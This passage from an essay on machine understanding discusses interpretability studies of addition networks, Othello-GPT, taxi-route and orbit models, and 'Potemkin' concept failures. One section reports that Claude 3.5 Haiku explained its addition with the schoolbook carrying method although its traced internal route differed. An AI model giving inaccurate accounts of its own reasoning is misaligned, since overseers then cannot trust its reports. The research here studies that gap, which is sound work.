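Geiger and colleagues compare this theorem to older arguments by Putnam and Searle that any object implements any program. Putnam gave his version in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a machine's program takes it through the states A, B, A, B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, because its surroundings keep affecting it. Call the rock's first and third states A, and its second and fourth B. The rock has now gone through A, B, A, B, so it has implemented the machine's program.

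Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in it must match the program's structure. He concluded that a thing is a computer only because somebody treats it as one.

The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened with other inputs. WordStar would have shown a Q if someone had pressed Q, but nobody has said what would count as pressing Q on the wall, or what the wall would have done. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives this reply and a rejoinder, that with enough freedom to define the states, one can also match everything the program would have done with other inputs. Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he still thought computation depended on an observer.

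Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger argument of this kind, because the matches it guarantees pass tests of what would happen under interventions. But the theorem is weaker than Putnam's argument in another way. It applies only when the network already gives the right answers for the task, whereas Putnam's argument applies even to a rock, which performs no task. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network that adds also implements quus.

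### Restricting the maps

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This excludes the code books, and there is some reason for it, since later layers can easily use information that earlier layers encode linearly. But Sutter and colleagues point out that some networks encode information in other ways, so a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network uses.

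Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead as well. They trained a map to link the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb, as though English required "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model follows such a rule. But one direction in the model's activations separates men from women, and another pushes the verb towards the singular or the plural. Because the map joined these two directions, swapping activations between sentences changed the verb as the invented rule predicts.

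They found the same thing in a more realistic case, the language model Llama 3.1 8B adding two-digit numbers. One hypothesis is that the model has a variable for carrying the one. If so, swapping in that variable from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. They trained a slightly more flexible map than a rotation, and the swaps worked. But when they removed the two dimensions that the map had picked out, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. The model is therefore very unlikely to have been relying on those dimensions to carry, although the researchers note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

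In these cases, further experiments showed that the match was false. Besides removing the dimensions, the researchers moved the model's activations to different points and checked which answer it gave at each. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region where the model writes plural verbs. For the invented rule, sentences about men and sentences about women lie in separate places, but the model writes singular verbs in both, although the rule requires plural verbs for women. A successful swap is therefore only one piece of evidence. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, for example that changing the activations doesn't switch on a normally dormant pathway.

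Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They think a network has a single ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, and that a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations layer by layer. This standard is stricter than matching the network's outputs, and it would count against an explanation that needed a code book. But the adding network's activations are the same whether we read its symbols as numbers to add or as powers of 4 to multiply, so matching the activations more closely would not decide between those readings.

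### Asking for predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement an algorithm through a very strange map, but they deny that such a match is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a map fitted to old cases may be useless for that. For example, a child who really compares the relation within each pair of pictures should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues report an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

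The demand for prediction also makes simplicity useful in a way that it wasn't in Kripke's argument. Kripke's sceptic asked what fact determines which rule a person follows, and simplicity could only help to choose between accounts of that fact. An algorithm proposed for a network has to predict what the network does, so even a simple one can turn out wrong. Geiger and colleagues make the testable suggestion that networks which generalise well tend to learn compact methods, which would make a compact description more likely to match how they work.

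Nobody can test the adding network on a new sum, but researchers can test predictions about what happens when they damage it. Suppose they remove every frequency except 14. If the network works by rotation and then gets 55 + 71 wrong, its most likely answers are 21 and 5, which lie at almost the same angle as the correct answer, 13, even though 12 and 14 are closer in value. The view that the network looks up its answers in a list gives no reason to expect this. Such an experiment could give us good grounds for saying that the network works by rotation, but not for saying whether it is adding or multiplying, because we would expect the same symbols to appear either way.

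## What if a model's behaviour and its mechanism point in different directions?

The adding network gets its sums right by a method that suits the task, so people who judge understanding by behaviour and people who judge it by mechanism have little to disagree about. They are more likely to disagree when a model answers correctly by an odd method, or defines a word correctly and then misuses it. Researchers have reported several such cases, and in some of them the model's mechanism suggests more understanding than its behaviour does.

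### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey's team, who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's steps from Dallas to Austin, also traced how it adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

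The model's route is odd but sound. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within 5 of the true sum is enough to pick out the right one. An estimate of 92, for example, is closer to 95 than to 85. The model seems to have memorised that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5, but children learn that by heart too. The researchers also found the model using the same route when nobody had written a sum, for instance when it had to work out the year a journal volume appeared.

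The false explanation looks more damaging, because being able to explain an answer is an ordinary criterion of understanding it. But a teacher who asks "How did you get that?" wants to know both why 95 is right and what the pupil did. Claude's reply explains well why 95 is right but misdescribes what Claude did. A pupil can usually answer both questions with one explanation, since he normally adds in the way he was taught to explain. Lindsey's team suggest that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

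People also give false accounts of their own methods. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold both at once. The solution is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Many people thought of this only after the experimenter had casually set a cord swinging, yet most didn't mention the swinging cord when he asked how they got the idea. They understood the solution even though they were wrong about where it came from.

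Someone who judges by abilities should therefore say that Claude's mistake about its method doesn't show that it fails to understand addition. She should still ask whether it can use the schoolbook method when told to write out each step of a long sum. If it can recite the method but can't follow it, its explanation is worth much less. Someone who judges by mechanism has more reason to doubt that Claude understands, because different mechanisms working in parallel produce the answer, with no single principle behind it. Beckmann and Queloz regard this as one of the main ways models differ from people.

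The finding concerns one model, since replaced by newer ones, and models' reports about themselves are sometimes right. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added a direction representing a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, which is too often to be luck but too seldom to make its reports reliable.

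### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Claude's behaviour on the sum was good, but its mechanism was surprising. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey listed a starting point, a destination and then turns such as "north" and "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and a third from random routes.

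All three models passed the tests that earlier researchers had used on Othello-GPT. Their next turn was nearly always legal, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current position from their activations. But legal moves can be a poor test. Vafa's team imagine a version of Connect 4 on a board 1,000 rows high, where players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, moves legally in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are seldom full.

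They therefore added a test of compression. If two routes lead to the same junction and the taxis have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network that had a map would treat the two routes alike. The researchers also tried detours, replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones and leaving it to find its way from there.

| Training routes | Probe finds the junction | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid journeys with no detours | Valid journeys when each turn has a 50 per cent chance of replacement |
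|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 97% |

The first two networks are like a driver who has memorised his routes and gets lost at the first closed road. We wouldn't say he knows Manhattan, even if a scan showed that his brain kept track of which junction he was at, because knowing a city also requires knowing how its junctions connect. The probe's result was therefore true, but it showed less than it seemed to.

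The third network is harder to judge. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by its routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. A few slips alone don't explain this, because correct routes that the researchers corrupted at the same rate gave a much better map. Yet the network coped with detours almost perfectly, and a taxi company would probably say that it knows its way around. The compression test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if the network allows even one continuation after the first route but not the second. The network had also trained on far more journeys than the others, which may explain part of its advantage.

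Vafa's team found a similar gap in eight language models from 2023 and 2024, which they tested on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers about what could come next. It scored 0.21 on this test, called compression, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models are old, and their scores may not hold for current ones.

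### Orbits without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would go because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the sun and the planet, and on the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The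 same procedure yielded Newton's law when they applied it to a model that was given the true positions, velocities and masses.

This was also a test of behaviour. The researchers chose it because the insides of large networks are hard to interpret and may not show how a network will behave on new data. They wanted to know how the network would extend what it had learned from a few examples, because scientists use theories this way.

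Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, then examined the network's internals and found a simpler reason for part of the failure. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, so the network lacked the good measure of distance needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

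Liu's team trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from growing. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, but the force only approximately. With two positions, it was the other way round. This makes sense, because if r₁ and r₂ are the planet's last two positions, measured from the sun, and Δt is the time between them, its next position is roughly

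r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ − GM(Δt)² r₂/|r₂|³.

The last term is the effect of the sun's gravity. A network given only two positions has to calculate something like this effect, whereas one given a hundred can fit a curve to them and extend the curve.

Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, and say scientific understanding requires the first. But the Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, because noise in any one position affected it less. People who judge by performance on familiar orbits should therefore prefer it. Those who prefer the Newtonian network need a bridge principle, and Liu's team offer one, that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for scientific understanding. They also speculate that only a Newtonian network would work in situations quite unlike its training.

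That part can be tested. Suppose a passing star suddenly pushes a planet onto a different ellipse. Two steps later, the Newtonian network is using only new positions, so it should predict the new orbit. The Keplerian network's input still includes dozens of positions from the old ellipse, so its predictions should be wrong for a good while. If they were, even someone who cares only about behaviour would have a reason to say that it understood less. Otherwise, we should doubt that it was just fitting ellipses. Liu's evidence also comes only from probes, so it doesn't show that the network uses the force.

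### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) compare one kind of behaviour with another. In their first example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When they asked it to fill a gap in a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. They then asked whether the word rhymed, and it said no.

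Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example. When asked whether something was an example, the models answered wrongly about 27.5 per cent of the time. The researchers report this as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would stand for guessing.

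Mancoridis and colleagues' explanation of why this matters bears on the difference between criteria and symptoms. They argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. An examiner can therefore ask a small set of questions that nobody with one of the usual misunderstandings would answer entirely correctly. They call such a set a keystone. It works for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people do.

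If this is right, a correct definition is good evidence of understanding partly because of a fact about people that we learned from experience. That makes the definition look more like a symptom than Hacker would allow. He could reply that definitions were never meant to be enough on their own. Teachers know pupils who can recite a definition but can't apply it, and they count using a word properly as a criterion as well. On his view, these models satisfy one criterion and fail another, so we should describe what they can and can't do instead of trying to decide whether they understand.

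The contrast with people is also less certain than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they measured failure rates only in models. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one. Some of the psychological examples came from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and readers who agree on what a bias is may still disagree about whether a post shows it.

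The team then asked models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in fewer than 2 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. But they didn't look inside any model, and the same mistakes could have other causes. Language models receive text as tokens, without sound, so a model might have the concept of rhyme but be bad at detecting rhymes. A person deaf from birth could be in the same position. If researchers found that the same features were active when a model defined rhyme and when it failed to produce one, they would have some reason to attribute the failure to the missing sound rather than to a poor grasp of the concept.

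All seven models in the main test date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the failure rates may well have fallen. But we still can't assume, without checking, that a test designed for people works for machines.

### Othello-GPT in the second half of the game

Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it to choose legal moves, but the record gets less accurate late in the game. To investigate, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg identified the first layer where their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the first layer where the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. If the network always worked out its moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves.

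From about the thirtieth move, halfway through the game, the moves often came before the squares, and increasingly so as the board filled up. This held even when the researchers required only 90 per cent of the squares, or only the squares that made each move legal. They suggest that the network has a simpler method for the later stages, when most of the empty squares are legal moves anyway. It might only need to check that a square is empty and has the right sort of neighbours.

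Beckmann and Queloz take this to mean that a model may switch from tracking the world to using a shortcut whenever the shortcut takes less computation. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also altered the network's record of the board in 1,000 positions from the second half of the game. Judged by the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions then averaged 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 when its record was left unchanged. So the network was still using its record of the board at that stage. It seems more likely that both methods run at once, and that later layers refine the shortcut's roughly correct results.

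Someone who thinks that understanding is having a certain mechanism has to accept an awkward result here. If the network understands the position at move 20 because it has an accurate record of the board, then it understands less at move 50, when the record is less accurate, even though its moves are still legal. Someone who judges by abilities needn't accept this, and can point out that an experienced player doesn't work out the whole board either when only two squares are left.

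But the legal moves don't show that the network could use its record of the board for anything else. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on Othello, then gave each one small new tasks that depended only on the board. The networks didn't reliably treat games with the same position alike, or games with different positions differently. A transformer that had learned to play was worse at distinguishing different positions than one with no training in the game, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. The networks tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves. These networks weren't Othello-GPT, and they made legal moves less often than it did. Still, a player who could tell you where you may move but couldn't learn to tell you who has more discs would have a limited understanding of the board.

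### Does behaviour have the last word?

In most of these cases, what researchers found inside a model mattered because of what the model might do next. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions partly as being able to use its mechanisms to predict what it will do on any input. On this view, internal evidence tells us where to look for more behaviour, but the behaviour always decides whether the system understands.

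Claude's addition shows how this would work. A pupil who forgets to carry gets a sum that is too low, and only when there is something to carry. Claude's answer should be ten too high or too low if its estimate is off by more than 5, which could happen with any sum. It might say that 32 + 41 is 83, because 83 is the nearest number ending in 3 to an estimate of 79. Anyone who found many such mistakes would think less of its grasp of addition. If there were none, and Claude could also follow the schoolbook method when asked, it is hard to see why its unusual method should count against it. The taxi networks support this view too. Once they had failed on the detours, the fact that a probe could find the junction was no reason to insist that they knew the city.

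However, people often withdraw a judgement that a system understands before they have seen it make a mistake. Block's lookup table makes no mistakes within the hour, yet most people immediately stop crediting it with thought when they learn how it works. Engineers who find that a model memorised the answers to a medical exam can disregard its marks without waiting for it to fail another. But these engineers, like the teacher who found the answer sheet, have only lost a reason to think that the model understands, and a good mark on a new exam could restore that reason.

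Claude's account of its own method is a better case for those who think internal evidence can overrule behaviour. A pattern of mistakes might be evidence of the method Claude used, but the account is false because of what happened inside the model. However fluent and consistent the explanation is, it can't outweigh a well-tested diagram of the actual steps. The diagram matters a great deal to whether Claude understands why it gave a certain answer, though it doesn't settle whether Claude understands addition. If a tax office's model refuses a widow's claim and cites a rule that played no part in the refusal, it hasn't told her the reason, even if the rule would have justified refusing.

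The office may also have to act on internal evidence before any behaviour supports it. Suppose the model has answered 10,000 letters correctly, but engineers then find that it ignores the date of death when it calculates inheritance tax. The date made no difference in any of those letters. The office should still stop using the model immediately, to prevent wrong answers to letters in which the date matters. It could confirm the engineers' finding by testing the model on a made-up letter of that kind.
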